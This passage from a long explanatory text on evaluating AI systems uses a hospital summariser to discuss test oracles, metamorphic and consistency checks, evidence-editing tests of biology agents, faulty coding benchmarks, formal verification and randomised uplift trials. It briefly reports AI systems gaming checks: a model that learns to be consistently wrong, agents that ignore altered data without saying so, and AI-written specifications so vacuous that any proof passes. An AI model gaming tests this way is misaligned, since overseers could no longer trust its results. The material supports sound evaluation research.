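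The hospital's two indicators differ in much the same way. To find unsupported statements, a grader can compare each sentence of a summary with the record, but to find omissions, it has to judge which missing facts would have changed the appointment. If its judgments about omissions are unreliable, the hospital may be tempted to report only unsupported statements. The supplier could then improve its score by including less in its summaries. The network recommends using automated tests as a baseline or for screening, with regular human review. The hospital could therefore have the grader check every summary for unsupported statements and keep its doctors' limited time for the omissions.

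## Checking properties when the right answer is unknown

An AI grader needs doctors' verdicts to correct its mistakes, and the hospital's doctors can supply only a few. Software testers can find errors without a verdict on the whole result, because even when nobody knows the right result, people often know something that must be true of it and can test for that. For example, the hospital has no list of correct summaries, but its staff know that the facts in a summary shouldn't depend on the order in which a clerk scanned the letters.

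### The test oracle problem

Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever tells them whether an output is correct. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* that testers usually assume they have an oracle but often don't have one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if using the oracle would take too much effort. People write some programs because they don't know the answer, and other programs produce more output than anyone can check. The record summariser has both problems, because no record has a single right summary and a doctor needs 25 minutes to read a record.

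Weyuker thought people could still test such programs to some extent. They can write a second program for the same task and see whether the two agree, though both may make the same mistake. They can also reject an output that can't be right. If a weather program forecasts 70°C for Amsterdam tomorrow, people can tell it has a bug without knowing what the temperature will be.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sort oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from other things the testers have, such as the manual, an earlier version of the program, or its outputs for related inputs. An implicit oracle checks for behavior that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, so it needs no knowledge of the program's purpose. Where testers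 have none of these, a person has to judge the output, and researchers can at most reduce the effort this takes.

Implicit oracles are the easiest to automate, but they miss most of what matters to the hospital. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work, which rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. A banking program that pays money into the wrong account may run smoothly, and so may a summariser that leaves out an allergy. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models and found that the simplest worked best.

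### Metamorphic relations

In 1998 the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed a derived oracle that compares a program's outputs with each other. It uses a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. If *f* is the program, *x* an input and *T* the change, the rule defines how *f*(*T*(*x*)) should relate to *f*(*x*) without specifying the correct value of either.

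The usual example is a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 37.2°, but sin(180° − *x*) = sin *x* for any angle *x*. If the program returns different values for 37.2° and 142.8°, at least one is wrong.

To test the summariser in this way, the hospital has it summarise a real record, then shuffles the entries without changing their dates or wording and has it summarise the record again. A doctor or a program lists the facts in each summary and compares the lists. This is much less work than checking a summary against its record, because it means comparing two 250-word texts without going back to the 6,000-word record. Language models may give different outputs for the same input, so the hospital should also have the system summarise the unshuffled record twice. If the facts differ as often between those two summaries as they do after shuffling, the order of the entries isn't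 the cause, although the summariser is still unstable.

Other changes to the record should alter the summary. If the hospital adds a severe allergy, the summary should mention it. The table gives four such tests, each with a bad system that would pass it and a reason a good system might fail it.

| Change to the record | Expected effect on the summary | A bad system that passes | Why a good system might fail |
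|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the entries | The facts stay the same. | One that prints the same text for every patient | Two equally important facts compete for the last line. |
| Add a severe allergy | The allergy appears. | One that copies out allergies and nothing else | A later letter says that tests ruled the allergy out. |
| Delete every mention of a medicine | The medicine disappears. | One that never lists medicines | A letter still mentions the medicine under a brand name that the hospital overlooked. |
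| Change a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg | The new dose appears. | One that copies doses but attaches them to the wrong medicines | The summary warns that the dose looks like a typing error. |

The shuffling test shows most clearly why a pass proves little. A program that prints "The patient is stable and has no urgent problems" for every record would pass every time, and so do better than a genuine summariser whose choice between two facts sometimes changes. The program would fail a test that adds an allergy to the record and checks whether the summary mentions it. But if it also copied out every line containing the word "allergy", it would pass both tests and still be useless.

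Adding more relations helps, but a wrong program may still satisfy them all, however many there are. A program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies the relation sin(180° − *x*) = sin *x*. The relation sin²*x* + sin²(90° − *x*) = 1 rules out that program, but not one that computes sines correctly and then drops the minus signs. The relation sin(−*x*) = −sin *x* rules out that one too. But a program that gets every sign wrong, returning −sin *x*, satisfies all three relations. One known value, sin 90° = 1, is enough to rule it out, so it is useful to combine relations with a few cases whose answers are known.

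Checking a relation between results can show that at least a certain share of them is wrong, but it can't show that the rest are right. Suppose a hospital has 200 records summarised before and after shuffling, and in 30 of the pairs the facts change in a way that no doctor would defend. At least one summary in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 30 of the 400 summaries, or 7.5%, are wrong, though the hospital doesn't know which ones. In general, if a share *d* of the pairs breaks a relation, at least *d*/2 of the results are wrong. But all 400 summaries could be wrong even if no pair broke the relation, for example if the summariser left out kidney results whatever the order.

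The main practical advantage is that doctors judge rules instead of summaries. They might need an hour to agree that adding a severe allergy to a record should make it appear in the summary, and to list the exceptions. A program can then apply the rule to thousands of records, and do so again whenever the supplier replaces the model. This largely addresses the concern that an evaluation will be out of date before the doctors finish it.

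Someone still has to think of the rules, and AI can help with this too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an AI agent that reads code, infers general properties it should have, and then tries many inputs to see whether any violate them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. The researchers validated the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them to the developers. Such checks are needed because an agent can infer a property that the developers never intended, and then report a bug when the rule itself is wrong.

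### Checking models that know more than their examiners

Metamorphic relations may be most valuable where experts can no longer tell whether work is good, as when commentators doubted AlphaGo's famous move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, 2023) proposes using them to examine AI models that outperform people. A person who can't tell whether a decision is correct may still see that two decisions are inconsistent.

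Fluri and colleagues tried this on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. A chess engine that plays far better than any human gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some years, although a record can only stand or improve. An AI model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal history. That shows something is wrong, even if nobody knows whether the defendant should have had bail.

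These examples show that strong models make mistakes that weaker examiners can find, but they don't show how closely consistency is related to accuracy. Forecasting can be used to test this, because the right answers eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a party will win an election and a 50% chance that it won't. A bettor can sell the model two bets that each pay €1, one on each outcome, for €0.60 and €0.50. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the bettor makes €0.10 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate.

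This is encouraging because the hospital could measure consistency now but would have to wait to measure accuracy. But the correlation comes from forecasters that were trying to forecast well. A model that answers "50%" to every question passes a check that the chances of a party winning and not winning add up to 100%. It fails a stricter check, that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, because it answers 50% for all three and 50% times 50% is 25%. If developers train a model to pass consistency checks, it may learn to make the same mistakes consistently, which could weaken the correlation.

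Testers can run such checks on a large scale because no person has to grade the answers. Steven Cho, Stefano Ruberto and Valerio Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from earlier research, programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. At that scale, programs have to change the inputs and compare the outputs, and both steps can go wrong. For example, a program that replaces words with synonyms may change the meaning of a sentence, and the test then counts a correct answer as a failure. The number of failures is therefore only as reliable as the relations. A hospital should have a doctor read a sample of the failures before it concludes that the summariser is at fault.

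### Editing the evidence

When an AI system writes in a summary that a diabetic patient takes metformin, a common diabetes medicine, it may have found this in the record or guessed it because most such patients do. The guess is usually right, so checking answers against a key won't reveal it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) looked for this kind of guessing in AI agents that analyse biological data.

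They argue that even a careful reading of a single run can't show whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Two agents could run the same code on the original data, see the same output and give the same answer, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data pointed elsewhere. A grader who sees only the original run has the same material from both agents and has to give them the same score. The grader can tell them apart only by changing the data.

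Zhang and Li took questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of which genes are active in individual cells. Of its 193 multiple-choice questions, 22 had an answer that a single statistic could determine from the supplied data. For four of these 22, the data didn't support the benchmark's own answer, so Zhang and Li dropped them and kept 18. They made three edited versions of the data for each question:

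- One version leaves the evidence intact. It shuffles the cells and genes and renames identifiers, so the answer should stay the same.
- One removes the evidence, so the agent should change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question.
- One reverses the evidence, so the agent should switch to the option that the data now support.

Before running any agent, they recomputed the statistic on every version to check that the edit had worked. They also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent read an old file name inside a compressed file and discovered from it that two genes had been swapped. A hospital that plants an allergy in a record needs similar care, because an entry in an unusual format may attract more attention than a real one.

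One benchmark question was which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. Six agents correctly answered PECAM1 in all 16 runs. Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the data, and the agents still chose it in every run, though in three they said the data were insufficient to decide. One agent noted that the gene was missing and picked it anyway as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, the agents switched to PAX7 in only five runs. The agents would score 100% on this question, but they responded properly to both edits in only three of the 16 runs.

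The six agents used five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The three Claude models, running in Anthropic's own agent software, averaged the following over all 18 questions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 95% |
| Correct with no data at all | 83% |
| Same answer after a harmless edit | 98% |
| Benchmark credit kept after the evidence was removed | 77% |
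| Followed the evidence when it was reversed | 61% |
| Correct, and responded to both removal and reversal | 41% |

Repeating a run on unchanged data also gave the same answer 98% of the time, so the harmless edits had no visible effect and chance explains little of the effect of the other edits. Zhang and Li call the last measure evidence-grounded accuracy, and it ranks the agents quite differently from ordinary accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but scored 31% on this measure, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and scored 56%. With six agents, this reversal could be due to chance. Part of Haiku's lead also came from changing its answer without saying that evidence was missing. When the measure required agents to say this explicitly, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

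To find out whether the agents were unable to follow the data or were relying on what they already knew, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. With the names removed, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Prior knowledge seems to explain much of their earlier failure to follow it, though removing the names also removed other clues.

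The agents may have been right to ignore some of the edits. A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked blood vessels would suspect a mix-up, because that contradicts decades of research. However, most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and the agents followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. The agents' answers are easier to defend when evidence was removed, because the questions had no option for "the data are insufficient", so even an agent that noticed the gap had to pick something. Adding that option more than halved the credit that agents kept after removal, without changing accuracy on the original data.

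For a question that biologists have already answered, an agent that remembers the answer is as good as one that works it out. But scientists usually want an agent to analyse data from new experiments, whose results it can't remember. A score of 95% on old questions is weak evidence that it can do this. The 41% is more relevant, although 18 questions that a single statistic can settle are a narrow sample of science.

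The edits also test the graders. Zhang and Li gave AI graders the original answer key and a condensed account of each run, without telling them that the data might be different. When the data was reversed, a run that followed the evidence had about a one in nine chance of outscoring a run that ignored it. This is partly because the key was now wrong, but the graders could see the analysis and could have given credit for it. When Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough, the chance rose to 83% for a grader based on Claude and 73% for one based on GPT.

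The hospital can run the same test with metformin by deleting every mention of it from a diabetic patient's record and checking whether the summary still lists it. It should then replace metformin with a less common medicine and check that the summary names the replacement. An error here would be especially dangerous in normal use, because doctors most need an accurate summary when a patient doesn't take the usual medicine.

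### Tests that accept bad code or reject good code

Programmers have relied on property checks for decades. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs, and most coding benchmarks use one to judge solutions. A test suite can accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

In METR's review, maintainers rejected many AI patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, so bad code can pass those tests. A longer test suite might have caught the patches that broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Tests rarely catch poorly written code, because they check what the code does when it runs.

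OpenAI found the opposite mistake in the same benchmark. Before it stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models often failed them. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected working code. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task didn't ask for. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to have problems, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the 500. If their tests accept only code that closely resembles the original fix, a model that solves every problem in its own way will score at most 84%. A higher score may then mean that the model has seen the original fixes. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that SWE-bench Verified is not the only benchmark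 with this problem.

The two mistakes can cancel out in the score and still matter to users. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 50 are good. The tests reject 15 good patches and accept 15 bad ones, so 50 pass and the score of 50% is correct. But if a company installs every patch that passes, 30% of the patches it installs will be bad, and it will have thrown away 15 good ones. Balanced mistakes are enough for a researcher who only wants to know how many good patches the model writes, but the company needs both kinds to be rare.

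Faulty tests also matter more as models improve. A few broken tasks hardly affect the score of a model that fails most tasks, but they cause most of the remaining failures once a model solves nearly all the sound ones. Differences between the leading models may then come almost entirely from the broken tasks.

### Proof for every input

A test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose, and the code may fail on others. Formal verification removes this limit by proving mathematically that the program has a property for every allowed input. Somebody first writes the property in a formal language, as a specification. A person or an AI model then writes the proof, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks each step.

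Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the language model writing the proof makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker itself is small, and its developers have verified it. An AI grader doesn't provide the same assurance, because somebody still has to check its verdict.

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how that has changed. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of more or less random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing relies on an implicit oracle and can try only a tiny share of the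 possible inputs, since the number of different files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

The project turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a fuzz test passes data to a library at a particular entry point and checks that the program ends normally. Claude proved that, for 239 entry points, the program will end normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs took a few weeks, and the kernel of the proof system Rocq checked them. They come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

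While trying to prove that the programs were safe, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, in libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them. OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries, so this is strong evidence that the proofs add something to testing. However, Claude had to patch some of the code before a proof was possible, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove, so the results don't show that Claude can verify any library.

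### What a proof leaves open

Every proof is about a model of the computer, and the real computer may differ. According to EconoTimes, the 239 proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread, has all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, and uses Linux on a RISC-V processor. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems with multiple threads, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. Most servers and laptops don't have RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for the far more common x86 family, whose instructions are harder to model. Both projects verify the compiled program rather than the source code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler translating the code correctly.

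An experiment from April 2026 shows how the gap can matter. A programmer asked Claude to attack a version of the compression library zlib written and verified in Lean, another proof system. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, the programmer first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up if told the code had no bugs. Claude ran the library more than 105 million times overnight. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is remarkable for software of this kind. It also found two bugs, but jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the programmer's conclusion that both were outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

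Better models of the computer can narrow this gap, but it is harder to make sure that the proved property is the one users need. A library that ends normally on every input may still give wrong answers. An image library could turn every photograph into a black rectangle and still have a valid proof that it never crashes, just as the program that prints the same sentence for every patient passes the shuffling test. Anthropic claims only that the programs have certain security properties, which allows for this possibility.

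A specification can cover more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format, which rules out most wrong answers too. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python and proved that it matches the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. But CPython has no complete formal definition, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This is Weyuker's suggestion of comparing two programs, and it was necessary because a proof can't show that its specification is right.

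AI makes this problem worse when it writes the specification as well as the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three possible failures: the checker may reject the proof, it may accept a proof that has nothing to do with the specification, or the proof may match a specification that fails to capture what people wanted. A simple program can catch many failures of the second kind by looking for a guarantee in the code that refers to something in the specification, but it can't catch a specification that is always true. For example, a developer might ask for a guarantee that every summary is "safe", and the AI model might define "safe" so that any text qualifies. The checker will accept the proof because the statement is true, but the guarantee doesn't rule out any unsafe summaries.

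In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe some software formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call the result good news, but say that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but still doesn't feel much confidence on hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people mean such different things by the term. A buyer should therefore ask exactly what the supplier has proved.

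In Wallach and colleagues' terms, a specification is a machine-readable systematized concept. A proof shows that the program satisfies the specification, but not that the specification has content validity. The properties that are easiest to specify may also matter least, so formal verification, like automated grading, can tempt people to check what is easy to check instead of what matters.

The hospital can't write a specification for a useful summary, because usefulness depends on what a doctor would do at the appointment. It can still verify parts of the system. Suppose ordinary software copies every entry from the record's coded list of allergies to the top of the summary, and the AI model writes the rest. A developer can prove that the software never drops an entry, whatever the list contains, which is a stronger guarantee than any number of tests with planted allergies. But if a patient's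 allergy is mentioned only in a scanned letter from 2009, the proof doesn't cover it. The hospital then depends on the AI model to include the allergy, and has to go back to testing the model by planting allergies in letters and counting how many reach the summary.

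## Measuring what happens when the system is used

Even when the summary mentions an allergy, the doctor may read only the first three lines and miss it. The hospital ultimately wants fewer patients to receive medicines they are allergic to, and it can count those patients. On this view, people should judge an AI system's results by the decisions, errors, time and harm that follow from using them, compared with what would have happened without the system.

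If a valid result is one that is good enough for its use, then doctors' approval, AI graders' scores and tests with shuffled records are all substitutes for measuring what happens in use, and somebody has to show that they predict it. Doctors may like summaries that change nothing, and a grader may mark down a clumsy summary that prevents an overdose. Counting allergic reactions doesn't require a reference summary or an agreed definition of "useful". Regulators already judge medicines by whether patients who take them do better than patients who don't, however convincing the theory behind a drug such as rentosertib is.

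Comparing these consequences with what would happen without the summariser is as important as measuring them. Without it, the hospital's doctors would have a few minutes to skim 6,000 words, and they overlook things too, so a summariser that omits some allergies may still be an improvement. But if doctors used to check the allergy list themselves and stop because they trust the summary, even fairly accurate summaries could lead to more missed allergies.

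What happens to one patient is weak evidence of whether that patient's summary was good. A doctor may happen to prescribe a safe drug after reading a summary that left out an allergy, and a patient may react badly after a perfect summary because nobody knew of the allergy. Only averages over many patients show whether the summaries help. The hospital also has to decide which consequences count and how much. If a study finds that the summariser saves every doctor an hour a day but causes one more missed allergy a month, somebody still has to weigh the time saved against the added harm.

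### Four ways to make the comparison

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence. A computer randomly selects the appointments for which the doctor gets a summary. Patients with and without summaries will then be alike on average in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If the groups differ in missed allergies by more than chance would explain, the summaries are the likely cause.

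If the hospital tosses the coin for each patient, the same doctor works with and without summaries on the same day and may carry habits from one to the other. The hospital can toss it for each doctor instead, but then it needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor sees *m* patients, and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same doctor, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many patients. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01, that is almost twice as many.

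A hospital that has already decided to introduce the summariser can stage the rollout clinic by clinic and compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting. In an invented example, missed allergies fall from 2.0% to 1.4% of appointments in the first clinics and from 2.0% to 1.8% in the waiting clinics, perhaps because the hospital hired a pharmacist. The estimated reduction due to the summariser is then 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.6. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the summariser, which is most plausible if the hospital draws the order by lot. If the keenest clinics go first, their enthusiasm may explain part of the improvement.

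A weaker option is to run the system without showing anyone its results, store them, and compare them with later events. This suits systems that make predictions, such as which patients will return to hospital within a month. The hospital could also store summaries for half a year, look up every patient who then reacted to a prescribed drug, and check whether the summary had mentioned the allergy. This puts no patient at risk from the AI system, but it can't show whether a doctor who read about the allergy would have acted on it. The comparison can also mislead once doctors see the results, because a doctor who reads that a patient will probably return may prevent it, which makes the prediction look wrong.

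The weakest design is monitoring, in which the hospital counts incidents after everyone has started using the system. Monitoring can reveal a sudden deterioration or a kind of harm nobody had thought of. But without a comparison group, the hospital can't tell whether a rise in missed allergies came from the summariser, a new intake of junior doctors or a busy winter.

### What a trial of the summariser would cost

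Suppose that doctors without summaries miss a recorded allergy in 2% of appointments, and the hospital hopes that summaries will lower this to 1.5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if the fall is real, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of patients in each group is roughly

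*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0344/0.000025, or about 10,800. The hospital would expect about 216 missed allergies in one group and 162 in the other.

At 300 appointments a day, the two groups would fill up in 72 working days if no patient came twice. If each of the 21,600 records takes 25 minutes to read, checking whether the doctors missed anything would take 9,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

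The hospital can reduce this by restricting the trial to patients with a recorded allergy. If one patient in five has one, the rates become 10% and 7.5%, and about 2,000 patients in each group are enough. Somebody then has to read 4,000 records instead of 21,600, though the trial takes nearly as long because these patients arrive no faster. However, the hospital would probably find them through its coded allergy list, which would leave out patients whose allergy appears only in an old letter. Those may be the patients a summary could help most.

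Larger effects can be detected with far fewer patients, and a fall from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300 in each group. Detecting a change in the time doctors spend preparing takes even fewer, because every appointment provides a measurement. If preparation time has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, 250 appointments in each group are enough to detect a saving of 2 minutes. A hospital with a limited budget could therefore get good evidence about time and none about harm.

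### Developers who felt faster

METR measured time in a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also free to use no AI at all. The effect was

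*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning a 38% reduction. The measured effect was a 19% increase.

Counting the developers' output might not have revealed this either. Earlier field studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise these counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code for the same purpose. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before the coin toss.

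The outcome still depended partly on the developers' own reports, because they recorded their own hours and knew when they could use AI. However, noting how long a task took is easier than guessing how long it would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They could not completely rule out that the experiment's design had some influence.

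The result may not hold in other settings. The developers knew their projects well, and those projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. A newcomer to a small project might gain a lot from the same tools. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would not help in the same setting.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

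METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these results beside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, from the first group (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
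| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so they don't show that AI saved time. But METR thinks it likely that AI now speeds developers up more than in early 2025, and that the new estimates of the speedup are too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

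Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, or 21.5% overall. If the developer submits only the first 70 to a randomized trial, the measured saving will be 5%. Random assignment makes that figure right for the submitted tasks, but it can't correct for the choice of which tasks to submit.

The first trial probably had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that were important or daunting, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe neatly. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result three months later.

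The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The hospital should therefore run the trial before doctors get used to the summariser. Once they are used to it, those who rely on it most may refuse to work without it. Doctors who do agree to work without it may still find a way to get summaries of the longest records, where the summariser might make the most difference.

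METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems, because participants can't hold back tasks and don't have to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everybody had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

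Surveys and usage data are cheaper than any of these experiments. In a report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, noting that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Data from everyday use cover far more kinds of work, but people choose when to use AI, so the tasks they do with it differ from those they do without it.

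### Patients who had a chatbot that knew the answer

The METR trial compared an impression with an outcome. A randomised study from the University of Oxford compared a test score with an outcome. Andrew Bean, who had also led the review of 445 benchmarks, published it with colleagues in 2026. In the study, 1,298 members of the public each read about invented patients, drawn from ten medical scenarios. They had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do, choosing from options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some got help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked.

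Given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who worked with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group. Users often left out symptoms that mattered, and sometimes a model mentioned the right condition but the user didn't adopt it. Bean and colleagues also had AI models play the users, but the simulations didn't predict how real people would do.

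The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the models scored 94.9% on their own, so more medical knowledge alone would hardly have helped people name the condition. The loss happened in the conversation, which testing the models alone did not cover. A hospital could make the same mistake if it tested whether its summaries contained every allergy but never watched a doctor use the summaries.

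The study has limits as evidence about consequences. It measured decisions rather than health outcomes. The participants weren't ill, and a frightened person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or less. Doctors also supplied the correct answers, so the outcome measure relied on expert judgement.

### Two drafts from NIST

In August 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a method for assessing the "real-world impact and outcomes" of AI systems. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows the framework's four stages to develop an assessment that suits its own objectives. In the finished assessment, the AI system goes through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". These blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure.

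The hospital might have two events, a session in which doctors work through old records and a month of real appointments. Its tools might be a stopwatch and a checklist of allergies, and its blocks might be preparation time and missed allergies, which both bear on usefulness. The Oxford study supports using more than one event, because the same models did well when tested alone but badly when people used them. But hospitals that tailor their assessments and use different events can't easily compare results. The vocabulary is also unsettled, since NIST asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

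The second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out in November and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI". Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they can do without it, so METR's first two trials and the Oxford study all measured it.

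Researchers also study uplift for dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons. They can't wait for the real consequence, so they watch people attempt harmless parts of the task and infer from those how much the AI would help with the rest. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about the difficulties of uplift studies. Researchers have only recently begun applying the old methods of randomised trials to AI systems that change every few months, and they have no settled standard yet.

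### Harm before the finding, and a new model after it

A trial may harm patients before its results are known. If the summariser raises the rate of missed allergies from 2% to 3%, about 108 more of the 10,800 patients in its group will have an allergy missed. The hospital can reduce this harm by checking the results partway through and stopping the trial if they are bad, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five checks at the usual 5% significance level, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 14%, so the hospital should require stronger evidence at the early checks. A hospital that skips the trial and gives everybody the summariser exposes twice as many patients to the same harm, and has no control group to compare them with.

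The supplier may also replace the model before the hospital has finished checking the records. The hospital can't repeat the trial for each new version, but it can do something like METR's pilot and compare the new model with the old one. It could give both versions the same few hundred stored records and have doctors look for omissions. If the old version was better than no summary, and the new one omits no more allergies, the new one is probably better than no summary too. This argument fails if the new version changes how doctors work, for instance if its summaries are so fluent that doctors stop opening the record.

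### Records collected for another purpose

Hospitals already keep incident logs, so a manager may want to use those instead of paying for a study. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such records as if they were designed for comparison. Its main example is self-driving cars. California required companies that tested these cars on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements, the occasions when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. People have used the figures to rank companies, although the state did not intend them for that.

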